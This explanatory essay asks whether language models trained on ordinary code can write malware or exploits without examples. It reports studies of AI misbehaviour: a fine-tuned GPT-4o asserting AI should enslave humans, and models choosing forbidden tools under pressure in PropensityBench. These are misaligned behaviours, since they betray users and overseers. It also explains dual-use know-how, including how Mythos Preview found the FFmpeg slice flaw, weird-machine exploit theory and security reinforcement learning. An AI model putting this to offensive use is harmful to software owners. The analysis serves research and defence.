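# Can a language model trained on ordinary code write malicious code it was never shown?

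## What counts as malicious code, and what "without examples" can mean

A large language model learns to write programs because much of the text it is trained to predict is source code. Nearly all of that code is harmless, such as websites, games, business tools and student exercises. Still, some models can now find previously unrecorded flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says this skill emerged without explicit training. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from ordinary programming skill and how much requires security texts, attack examples or practice on security tasks.

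Part of the disagreement is about words. "Malicious code" includes both easy and very hard programs to write. "Never shown" has at least four meanings, one of which is true of almost no real model.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner forbids. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code. Malware is a program written to harm or deceive the owner of the machine it runs on. A criminal may use an exploit to get into a computer and then install malware there, but either can occur alone. For example, malware often arrives without an exploit when someone opens an attachment.

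Malware does little that ordinary programs don't also do. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. It reads files, encrypts them, writes them back and sends data over a network. An encrypted backup program does nearly the same things. The two differ in who holds the key and whether the owner agreed.

Studies of real malware fit this picture. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), an analysis of malware source code, found that malware shared code fragments with four of ten harmless projects. The shared fragments were ordinary compression routines and hashing routines (which compute short fingerprints of data), of the kind also present in Git, the gcc compiler and the Linux kernel. *Virtual Machine Introspection Based Malware Behavior Profiling and Family Grouping* (2017) compared families of malware with Internet Explorer, Chrome, MSN Messenger and Paint while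 the programs ran, and found that both groups called the same Windows functions but with quite different parameters. *A Benchmark API Call Dataset for Windows PE Malware Classification* (2019) attributes malicious behavior to the entire set of requests that a program makes to the operating system.

The overlap is incomplete. In the 2017 comparison, malware tended to launch other programs through a function that none of the four harmless programs used, and it sometimes loaded library files from unusual folders. But four programs is a small sample, and a function that is rare in ordinary software is still documented. Function calls alone don't show whether code is malicious, so *MalTotal* (2026), a system for finding malicious packages in public code repositories, first scans for calls to sensitive functions and then has a language model judge what the suspicious code is for.

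Exploits are different because they have to break an assumption the program's author made. Suppose a program sets aside room for messages of a certain length because its author assumed no sender would exceed it. If the program never checks the length, a longer message spills into memory that holds something else, and in bad cases the sender can control what the machine does next. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the message is the exploit. The exploit's writer must spot an assumption the author probably never wrote down, find an input that violates it, and use the failure to do more than crash the program.

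Ordinary code has few demonstrations of that last step but many of the first, since bug reports, fixes and tests all record assumptions that failed. A competent programming model therefore already has most of the parts of simple malware, and it would not be very surprising if it could write some without having seen examples. The main disagreement is about exploits.

### How a model gets its skills

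Pretraining is the first stage and usually the one that uses the most text. The model is given a stretch of text or code and predicts what comes next, and training adjusts its internal weights to make its predictions slightly better. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, listed all the training data for its StarCoder2 family of code models in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The largest model was trained on more than 913 billion distinct tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of these were source code in 619 languages, but the data also included a lot of prose, such as discussions of bugs, code reviews, 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers, free programming textbooks, scientific papers and the English Wikipedia. A newer and larger collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), covers 224 million GitHub repositories, and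 Hugging Face puts the portion prepared for training at about 4.9 trillion tokens.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or they have people or other models rate its answers and then train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, happens at this stage. People usually call extra training on a small set of examples for one narrow purpose fine-tuning.

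Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a form of post-training in which a program checks each of the model's attempts at a task. If the task is to repair a bug, for example, the model tries many times, the program runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a solution. The same method works for security tasks such as capture-the-flag, where finding a hidden string proves that the model broke into the target, so the program only has to check the string. Post-training on security tasks like this is targeted training, unlike training on general coding tasks. In principle, a model could get good at exploits through practice without ever having read one, so practice and examples need separate treatment.

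### Four meanings of "without examples"

Somebody who reports that a model wrote an exploit without examples could mean any of these:

- no malicious code appeared anywhere in the training data;
- the developer gave the model no targeted training;
- the training data held no record of this particular flaw or exploit;
- the prompt contained no example.

A prompt without examples is the easiest condition to meet, because any bare request meets it. It is also the weakest evidence that a model can write malicious code it was never shown, because the pretraining data may have included thousands of relevant examples.

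A more interesting sense of "without examples" is that the training data contains no record of the particular flaw, which can be checked using dates. The Stack v3 holds GitHub as it stood on August 7, 2025, so it cannot contain a report of a flaw first discovered that October. A model that finds a true zero-day therefore comes close to meeting this condition by definition. However, post-training data may be newer than the pretraining collection. The collection can also easily include the flawed program itself and reports of very similar flaws in other programs, so a new discovery may still be a variation on flaws the model has seen.

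Outsiders usually have to take the developer's word on whether a model had targeted training, because the leading companies don't publish their post-training tasks. Open projects are easier to check. BigCode added several small, high-quality datasets to StarCoder2's training data, which contain programming problems, mathematics questions and formal proofs, but no security exercises. StarCoder2 is therefore a reasonable example of a model without targeted training, though not of a model that never saw malicious code.

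### What code collections contain

Public code includes malware, published exploits and security researchers' tools, and public text explains how they work. A developer who doesn't want a model to learn from this material has to remove it before training, which is called data filtering. Researchers have done this thoroughly for some hazardous subjects, mostly in biology, but the builders of code datasets have done much less of it.

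BigCode's first effort to remove malicious code was small. According to *StarCoder* (2023), a detection tool on the Hugging Face platform flagged 654 files in the collection as unsafe, and BigCode removed them. BigCode warned that undetected malicious code might remain and that StarCoder might be able to generate malware. The model's license bans using it to do so.

For StarCoder2, BigCode ran an antivirus program, ClamAV, with extra signatures from an outside supplier. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000.

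This figure does not prove that the remaining data were clean or that malware is extremely rare on GitHub. An antivirus signature matches malware that somebody has already catalogued, and BigCode left out the signatures most prone to false alarms. The scan also covered only source code, pull requests (proposed changes and the discussion around them), notebooks and bug reports. It skipped documentation, scientific papers, Wikipedia, web pages on mathematics, Stack Overflow and the small curated sets. By BigCode's token counts, the skipped material makes up about 68 billion of the largest model's 913 billion tokens. Most prose explanations of attacks would be in that material, and malware scanners aren't designed to detect them anyway.

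The Stack v3 seems to have gone backward on malware scanning. The cleaning steps that Hugging Face lists are license detection, removal of near-duplicates, quality filters and masking of personal information, with no malware scan. The quality filters drop files with very large blocks of encoded data, which probably removes some disguised malware by accident. But Hugging Face warns that the dataset "may contain malicious code" and that people could use models trained on it to generate malware. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the release, repeats the warning. This matters because developers train models on The Stack. Nvidia and JetBrains both used earlier versions, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, calls the Stack family the most influential resource for pretraining them.

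Malware writers rarely publish their source code, according to *MASCOT* (2025), but enough of it is public for the MASCOT team to have built a dataset from GitHub. They searched for the names of known malware families, then followed each contributor's other projects and the copies that other users had made. Much of the code was identified as malware in the project description. For its tests, *MalTotal* started from 4,430 malicious JavaScript packages and 3,770 malicious Python packages, then removed repetitive ones. It also used 870 suspected GitHub repositories in other languages, which three reviewers checked by hand because the automatic labels included false alarms and spam. These numbers are tiny compared with hundreds of millions of repositories, though they count only what researchers found. The Stack v3 crawl aimed to cover every public repository in two large indexes and kept files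 with permissive licenses or none, so it very likely picked up some of the same material.

Some dataset builders include malware on purpose. *SBAN* (2025), a dataset offered for pretraining language models, has 676,151 malware samples in source form, many of them reconstructed from compiled programs, and about 2.95 million harmless ones, so nearly a fifth of it is malware. This doesn't show that any major developer has trained on it.

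Training data can also contain harmful material that is not a program, such as the address of a scam site. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) argues that developers crawl billions of web pages with minimal quality control and so build malicious content into their models. It describes a test for one symptom of this, in which researchers send ordinary programming requests to commercial models and check whether the code they return contains the addresses of known scam sites.

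Few developers of general-purpose models could therefore honestly claim that their training data contains no malicious code. They could defend narrower claims, such as that they didn't train the model specifically on malicious code, or that the data contains no record of the flaw in question.

### Ability and willingness

A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. Refusal and inability are easy to confuse because many public tests, including the thirteen sets of malicious-code requests reviewed in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), measure only whether a model refuses. If a model refuses every request, its score doesn't show what it could have written, and a model that agrees to every request may produce code that doesn't work.

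Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model is willing to do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The follow-up by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports that the training set had 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a vulnerability. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on held-out tasks, while the original rarely did. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20 percent of the time, compared with zero for the original. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

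This experiment is not evidence about where dangerous coding skill comes from. The 6,000 training examples contained vulnerabilities, which are neither exploits nor malware. They may have taught GPT-4o how to write such flaws or only to stop avoiding them, and the experiment did not try to distinguish the two. In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user openly asked for it, for example for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Because both models trained on the same code, they should have gained about the same skill from it, yet they behaved differently. In a further experiment, fine-tuning on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, and no code at all, also produced some misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so they had not simply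 lost their inhibitions.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more capable models are also better behaved, which could be true even if ability and willingness are separate. Each scenario gave one of twelve models from 2024 and 2025 a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly forbade. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines or money, and recorded whether the model ever switched to the forbidden tool. The 5,874 tests covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Without pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of cases on average. Under pressure, the average was 46.9 percent, ranging from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

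The design deliberately avoids testing ability. The forbidden tool needs no input, so a model that couldn't write any exploit code can still "choose" to launch an exploit. Willingness depended on details as superficial as the tool's name. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini launched it rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

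Sehwag and colleagues then compared each model's safety, defined as 100 minus its percentage of forbidden choices, with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The correlation was very weak, about 0.10. With only twelve models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. LMArena ratings are also only a loose measure of programming skill. The result doesn't support the hope that better models will be safer by default, but it doesn't rule it out either, and it isn't evidence about whether a model that is good at programming is also good at exploits.

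## The case that general programming skill is enough

The best-known statement of this view comes from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026. The model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and had written working exploits for many of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy."

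Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a program that gives defenders early access to the model, similarly describes the skills as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills," where "agentic" means working through a long task with tools. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tests coding models against risk scenarios drawn up by Meta, is more cautious. It says only that models with strong coding skills "may also" be able to automate security tasks, for attack or defense.

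If Anthropic is right, a developer that wanted to keep its model from gaining this ability would have to make it worse at programming, because declining to teach it attacks wouldn't be enough. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that every other leading developer is pursuing the same general improvements, so models with similar abilities may soon reach criminals too.

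### Fixing and exploiting

Carlini and colleagues briefly explain their claim by saying that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. The implied argument is that a programmer repairing a flaw has to find the same failed assumption as an attacker, and the same inputs that trigger the failure. The programmer then changes the code so that the bad input does no harm, while the attacker looks for a version of the input that does something useful to them.

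Bratus and Shubina, in *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, make a similar case in more detail. They were arguing against laws to regulate exploits, so they had a reason to stress the similarity. They say the "only technical difference" between writing exploits and normal programming is that an exploit makes the target compute something its engineers didn't anticipate and its vendor doesn't want, and that it depends on a deeper understanding of how the system actually works, not how it's documented. They add that debugging, testing and repairing a running program all use the same techniques. For instance, testers trigger errors on purpose, and a debugger can divert a program from its normal path.

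Anthropic's searches for vulnerabilities are consistent with the view that general programming skill is enough. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a program with its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check, sometimes with a debugger. Programmers look for bugs the same way. Some of the flaws it found were gaps between what the code did and what it was meant to do, such as logins that let people in without a password, rather than low-level coding errors. Noticing such a gap requires an understanding of what a login is for, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

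According to the same post, Anthropic had said a month earlier that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that model almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. This seems to count against the argument. If both tasks need the same understanding, Opus 4.6 should have been able to do both.

A plausible answer is that understanding the flaw is only the start of an exploit, and many further steps have to work too. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes all 20 about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so their success rates would be higher, but steady progress in general reliability could still look like a sudden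 new skill. Security training would produce the same jump, so we can't tell from the jump which of the two caused it.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raises a different problem. Independent researchers have found that models which detect nearly every real bug also report plausible-sounding vulnerabilities in code that has already been patched. A model that can't tell the patched version from the broken one doesn't understand the flaw as the argument requires. It may only recognize the kind of code in which such flaws tend to occur. Anthropic's record on false alarms is good. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. But the team concentrated on memory errors partly because a checking tool can confirm them automatically, so this accuracy is due to both the model and the tool.

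### Exploits as programs

Long before language models could program, exploit writers had a theory of their work that supports Anthropic's view, because it describes exploits as programs. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how the theory grew out of practice. Early exploits carried the attacker's own machine code into the target. In 1997 a researcher showed that this was unnecessary, because the target already contained code that would do the job, and by about 2000 exploit writers were combining pieces of the target's code into longer sequences. The work had come to resemble programming in a strange language whose instructions were bits of the target's own behavior. The paper calls the unintended computer inside the target a "weird machine," and an exploit is a program for it. It also treats a working exploit as a kind of proof that the target can do something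 its designers thought it couldn't.

The idea stayed informal until 2017, when Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gave it exact definitions. He starts from the machine that the programmer meant to build, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a real computer. The computer's possible states then fall into three groups:

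- sane states, each of which represents a state of the intended machine;
- transitory states, which the computer passes through on its way from one sane state to another;
- weird states, meaning everything else.

A vulnerability can put the computer into a weird state, where the program keeps applying its usual rules to data that no longer have the meaning the rules depend on. Each new input still triggers one of the rules, so whoever supplies the input is in effect choosing instructions. The resulting computing device is the weird machine, and an exploit is, in Dullien's words, "just" a program for it that violates a security property of the intended machine.

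A security property is a precise statement about what must never happen, or may happen with at most a certain probability. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own 32-bit password. The property is that nobody can do better than guessing, so after *n* interactions the chance of extracting a given secret must be at most *n*/2³² (2³² is about 4.3 billion).

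Dullien wrote two versions of this server. One keeps the secrets in a plain array, and the other uses linked lists, in which each record holds the location of the next. He then imagined an attacker who can flip a single bit of the server's memory at any moment. This attacker can get the secret from the linked-list version. Dullien proved that flipping a bit in the array version helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra interactions would. By the formula above, that adds at most about 1 in 430,000 to the chance of success. The two servers do the same job but use different data structures, a first-year topic in computer science.

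A weird machine's instructions arise from the particular program and the particular weird state. Nobody designed or documented them, and Dullien notes that the attacker has to infer what they do from the target. A collection of exploits for other programs therefore can't supply them. An attacker can work them out by reading unfamiliar code closely and predicting accurately how it will behave on odd inputs, which are skills that general coding work also demands.

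Exploits are still hard to write. Dullien compares a vulnerability to an assembly language (a very low-level programming language) for a computer that no one has programmed before or designed to be programmed. He lists several flaws that much of the field wrongly judged unexploitable.

Some of the work of writing an exploit is also the same each time. Exploit writers have to reduce the effects of a flaw to a few reliable operations and then combine these into a program. Bratus and colleagues call this part of the work "a well-understood craft," and credit decades of earlier exploits for it. A model could have learned some of the craft from published examples, but probably not all of it if Dullien is right that practitioners rarely write their knowledge down.

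### Why no test can catch every virus

If malicious programs are so much like other programs, can a developer even remove them from the training data? A famous theorem suggests that there is no perfect way to do it. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. He then proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. The proof is short:

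1. Suppose there is a procedure D that takes any program and always gives the right verdict, "virus" or "not a virus."
2. Write a program C that runs D on C itself.
3. Make C do nothing if the verdict is "virus," and infect another program if the verdict is "not a virus."
4. If D's verdict is "virus," C infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the verdict is "not a virus," C infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong about C in both cases, and therefore no such D exists.

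Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't solve the problem because, as Cohen points out, a virus uses system services that are legitimate in other programs. By his definition, even a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. He also describes a benign virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses programs to save disk space.

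The theorem is weaker support for the general-skill view than it may seem. It concerns recognizing viruses, not learning to write them. It is also a worst-case result, as Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, because a contradiction of this kind needs only one specially constructed program. The result therefore rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right nearly all the time, with some false alarms and misses. Cohen himself noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and that people might accept a detector that makes mistakes in both directions.

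Someone filtering training data is in a better position still. To defeat the filter in the way the proof requires, a file would have to contain the filter itself, and hardly anyone uploading code to GitHub has written such a file. False alarms also do less harm. An antivirus product annoys its customers when it blocks harmless programs, but a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a few thousand harmless files out of hundreds of millions, so the filter can be strict. The harder problem is that even the best malware filter leaves in everything that malware has in common with other software.

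Cohen's experiments are arguably better evidence for the general-skill view than his theorem. He had the idea for the first virus on November 3, 1983, and finished it after eight hours of expert work. On VMS, a novice user wrote a prototype in 20 hours without help. On a Univac 1108 mainframe, the virus made its first infection after 18 hours of computer use. Its author had never used the machine, and the only help came from a programmer who hadn't used it for five years. The Univac virus did not rely on any flaw in the system.

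These programmers had hardly any viruses to learn from, so ordinary skill was evidently enough for them. The comparison is limited, however, because they were writing malware, not exploits, and somebody had already explained the idea to them. Cohen remarks that a specific attack isn't difficult to develop "once the nature of a viral attack is understood."

### A flaw in FFmpeg

General programming skill may be enough for writing exploits, or at least for finding the vulnerabilities they use. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that nearly every major video service relies on. The flaw was in the part that decodes H.264, a common video format, and FFmpeg's developers have since fixed it.

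An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, which the decoder numbers. The decoder records the slice number of each small block of the picture in a table. When the decoder smooths the edge between two blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but it may use them only if both blocks are in the same slice. To check, it compares the current slice number with the neighbor's entry in the table.

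The slice counter is a 32-bit number that can go past two billion. The table entries are 16-bit numbers, which can only hold values from 0 to 65,535. At the start, the program fills the table with a marker that means "no slice here yet." It does this by setting every bit to 1, and sixteen 1s in binary make 65,535.

Slice 12 goes into the table as 12, and slice 65,534 goes in as 65,534. Neither number matches the marker for an empty entry, but 65,535 does. When the decoder compares slice 65,535 with an empty entry, it finds a match and treats a neighbor that doesn't exist as part of the current slice.

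Many people who have never thought about computer security have seen this kind of mistake. If an office enters 99 in a form's two-digit age field to mean "unknown," it can't tell a 99-year-old applicant from one whose age is missing.

To find the FFmpeg flaw, a reader had to notice that the counter and the table entries had different sizes, work out what number sixteen 1 bits represent, and see that nothing stopped the counter from reaching 65,535. This takes patience and integer arithmetic, but no knowledge of how attackers operate. The repair depends on the same facts, since either larger table entries or a limit on the slice number would remove the collision.

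The flaw was still easy to miss. The marker dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability that human reviewers overlooked for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Much of that testing feeds FFmpeg randomly generated video files and watches for crashes. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so random variations on it would probably almost never reach slice 65,535. Someone reading the code carefully can find the flaw without having to generate such a file.

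This example is limited evidence. Anthropic picked it as especially interesting from the results of several hundred runs on FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so it illustrates only how the model finds vulnerabilities, the task that overlaps most with ordinary programming. Arithmetic is enough to find this flaw, but Mythos Preview may not have relied on arithmetic alone. Values that collide with markers are a familiar type of bug, and the model's training data may well have included security reports about similar ones.

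### What Mythos Preview had already read

Anthropic said it "did not explicitly train" the model for exploitation, but the model may still have seen security material without such targeted training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes training data of several kinds: material openly available online, datasets both public and private, and synthetic text that other models produced. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying data, but not removing texts about attacks.

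Some observers who are just as impressed by the new models attribute their skill partly to training material about hacking. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes the agents' skill to countless solutions of capture-the-flag tasks, research papers on exploitation and conference talks. Thomas Ptacek's explanation also leaves room for such material, although his remark that "you can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research" might suggest that general skill is enough. *3rd April 2026* (2026), a blog entry on his essay, sums up his explanation as a mixture of "baked-in knowledge," pattern matching and brute force, and baked-in knowledge can include knowledge of attacks.

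One exploit that Carlini and colleagues describe gave complete control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system. The vulnerability was a zero-day, but they call the technique used to exploit it standard, and Bratus and Shubina date detailed public accounts of such techniques to 2000 and 2001. The model therefore didn't need to reinvent the technique, though it may have been able to.

The argument gives good reason to think that programming and exploitation draw on largely the same skills, but not that a model trained only on harmless code would combine them. Such a model could have learned how 16-bit numbers behave, how a video decoder works and how to use a debugger, and still never treat somebody else's program as a machine that can be programmed through its bugs. Cohen gave his novices the equivalent idea for viruses. A model without examples would have to generate the idea unaided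 or take it from the prompt, and a request for an exploit already contains part of it.

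## The case that specific knowledge or training is needed

People who doubt that general programming skill is enough give two independent reasons. Some think a model needs practice on security tasks, whatever it has read. Others think some harms depend on scarce facts and hands-on know-how that reasoning can't replace, so a developer can prevent them by withholding that material from training.

### Practice on security tasks

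In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that most of the model's skill at attacks came from reinforcement learning on attacks. He suspected that Anthropic had made such training a serious part of post-training, probably for the first time. His argument contradicts Anthropic's own account, and he called it highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

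Millidge argues mainly from the pattern of Mythos Preview's scores. In his view, a larger pretraining run makes a model modestly better at nearly everything, while a sudden jump in one skill usually means the developer built training tasks for that skill. He thinks this happened earlier with competition mathematics and programming, and with longer software projects. Mythos Preview's scores rose enormously on security, substantially on software engineering and less in most other areas. He would expect that pattern if Anthropic had added security tasks to an already strong set of coding tasks.

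He also argues that security suits the method almost perfectly. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Open-source software provides a vast supply of targets, and developers had already built isolated test machines for training on coding tasks. Anthropic also had security tests from its safety evaluations that it could have turned into training tasks. In this account, coding skill only lets the model succeed often enough at the start for training to work.

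The jump may have been less sudden than Millidge assumed. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tracked these skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports a step up over earlier models but notes that performance "was already rapidly improving." A jump needs less special explanation when performance was already rising fast.

Anthropic had also worked specifically on security skills before. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls earlier models' security skills "byproducts" of developing generally useful assistants, but then describes a small team that set out to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favored attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did better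 with one attempt per task than the more expensive Opus 4.1 did with ten. The focused work may well explain that, though Sonnet 4.5 was also the newer model. This doesn't show whether Mythos Preview had similar training.

OpenAI's figures are similarly hard to interpret. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" and reports a score of 77.6 percent on capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 67.4 percent for its predecessor, GPT‑5.2‑Codex. But its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures general command-line work, rose even more, from 64.0 to 77.3 percent. The better security score could come from the direct training, better use of tools, or both. GPT‑5.2‑Codex had also improved without such training, and *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) advertised its "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities."

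Millidge predicted that other laboratories would reach similar levels, and that open models probably would within a year, because he thought the bottleneck was building the training tasks, not the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June some people were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. This fits his forecast for other laboratories but does little to support his explanation, because if general skill is enough, any laboratory that catches up in programming should also catch up in security.

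### How practice produces skill

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its latest models, is one of the more detailed public accounts of such training. In each security task, the model receives a real program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Tens of thousands of confirmed cases come from a public bug-hunting project. Because complex programs can crash in many ways, a simple checker compares the type and location of the crash with the recorded ones. Xiaomi decided against using a language model to judge the results because the model gave different verdicts on the same input.

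The model attempts each task 16 times, and the training method compares the attempts with one another. Suppose that a successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. The method gives attempt *i* an "advantage," which is its reward minus the average reward of its group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) states it like this for *n* attempts:

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *rₙ*) / *n*

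Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt out of 64 succeeds, the average reward is 1/64. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 63/64, or about 0.98, and each failure gets about −0.016, so the model moves strongly toward what worked.

If all 64 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the more common form of the formula, which also divides by the spread of the rewards plus a small constant, but zero divided by a constant is still zero. The model also learns nothing when all 64 attempts succeed, because every reward again equals the average, and Xiaomi discards both kinds of group.

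If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 64 attempts, this is about 6.2 percent for a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent and about 0.064 percent for a model with a success rate of 0.001 percent. Out of 10,000 tasks, the first model would learn something from about 620 and the second from about six.

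The difference in skill behind these numbers can be fairly small. On the 20-step exploit described earlier, a model that gets each step right about 71 percent of the time succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right about 56 percent of the time succeeds 0.001 percent of the time. Coding skill can therefore determine whether targeted training gets started at all. This would also explain why earlier developers might have tried security training and gained little from it.

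Tasks of moderate difficulty work best. With eight attempts per task, a success rate between 20 and 80 percent produces both successes and failures at least 83 percent of the time, and *DRIFT* (2026) treats this as the range where the method works reliably. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance. But weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that wasting attempts on these problems held them back.

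The model's starting skill may also affect what it learns. *CoRPO* (2025) cites findings that this kind of training mostly reinforces solutions the model is already likely to produce, rather than rare ones. A model that sometimes finds an unusual route to an exploit may therefore end up using only more common routes.

Developers can get around the starting problem, but often by adding specific knowledge. In *Minerva* (2026), a project on analyzing security threats, the researchers showed the model the answers to some hard questions so that it could write correct worked examples, then trained it on those with the answers hidden. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a second model that had read a published solution to give the first one hints, because the first rarely captured a flag without guidance. They consider the scarcity of good training data a more serious obstacle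 for open models than those models' weakness as agents. A few hundred examples can help substantially, judging by *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), which reports gains of up to 9.9 percent from 486 records of security practice.

Partial credit would also help, but it is hard to award fairly. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) rewarded mainly the verified final outcome because it had no reliable general way to check intermediate progress.

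Xiaomi reported large gains on security tests, but its results don't isolate the effect of training on security tasks. The larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 94.0 on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, up from its predecessor's 40.0. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits and not just a crash, the score rose from 0.2 to 17.8. But security tasks made up only 4 percent of the reinforcement learning mix, and the model improved at nearly everything. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 19.0 to 71.9.

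The comparison between Xiaomi's two new models is more informative. The smaller one, Flash, matched Pro on CyberGym with 95.1 but scored only 6.0 on ExploitGym. Practice might let a smaller model catch up on the task it practiced, while going beyond that task still takes more general ability. This evidence is only suggestive, because both models scored so close to the top of the CyberGym scale that the test could miss a real difference between them.

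### Facts, procedures and tacit skill

The clearest statement of the argument from scarce knowledge comes from work on removing hazardous biology from training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge that comes from only a small subset of the training documents. They don't expect it to work against tendencies, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them. They offer this hypothesis to explain why filtering had worked well in some experiments and poorly in others.

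Reasoning can replace some kinds of knowledge more easily than others. Someone has to measure the temperature at which a particular enzyme stops working, for example, and even a brilliant chemist who hasn't seen the measurement can only estimate it from similar enzymes.

Someone who understands the purpose of each step in a procedure, such as a recipe for growing cells, can often reconstruct a missing step, especially if they can try it and see what goes wrong. If they can't try it, they may not notice a plausible but wrong step until the end.

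Tacit skill is what experts can do but haven't written down, or can't. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides it into three types:

- somatic, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette;
- weak, such as small adjustments to a laboratory method that nobody has documented but an expert could explain;
- communal, which arises when people from several fields combine what they know.

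The paper predicts that AI assistants will lower the barriers from the other two types but leave the somatic type largely untouched. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can find the unstated rules in a record of experts' decisions and put them into words that help novices. This is a more optimistic view of what models can do, and in this context a more worrying one. If it is right, some skill is tacit only because nobody has analyzed the right data in the right way. The method still needs a record of what the experts did.

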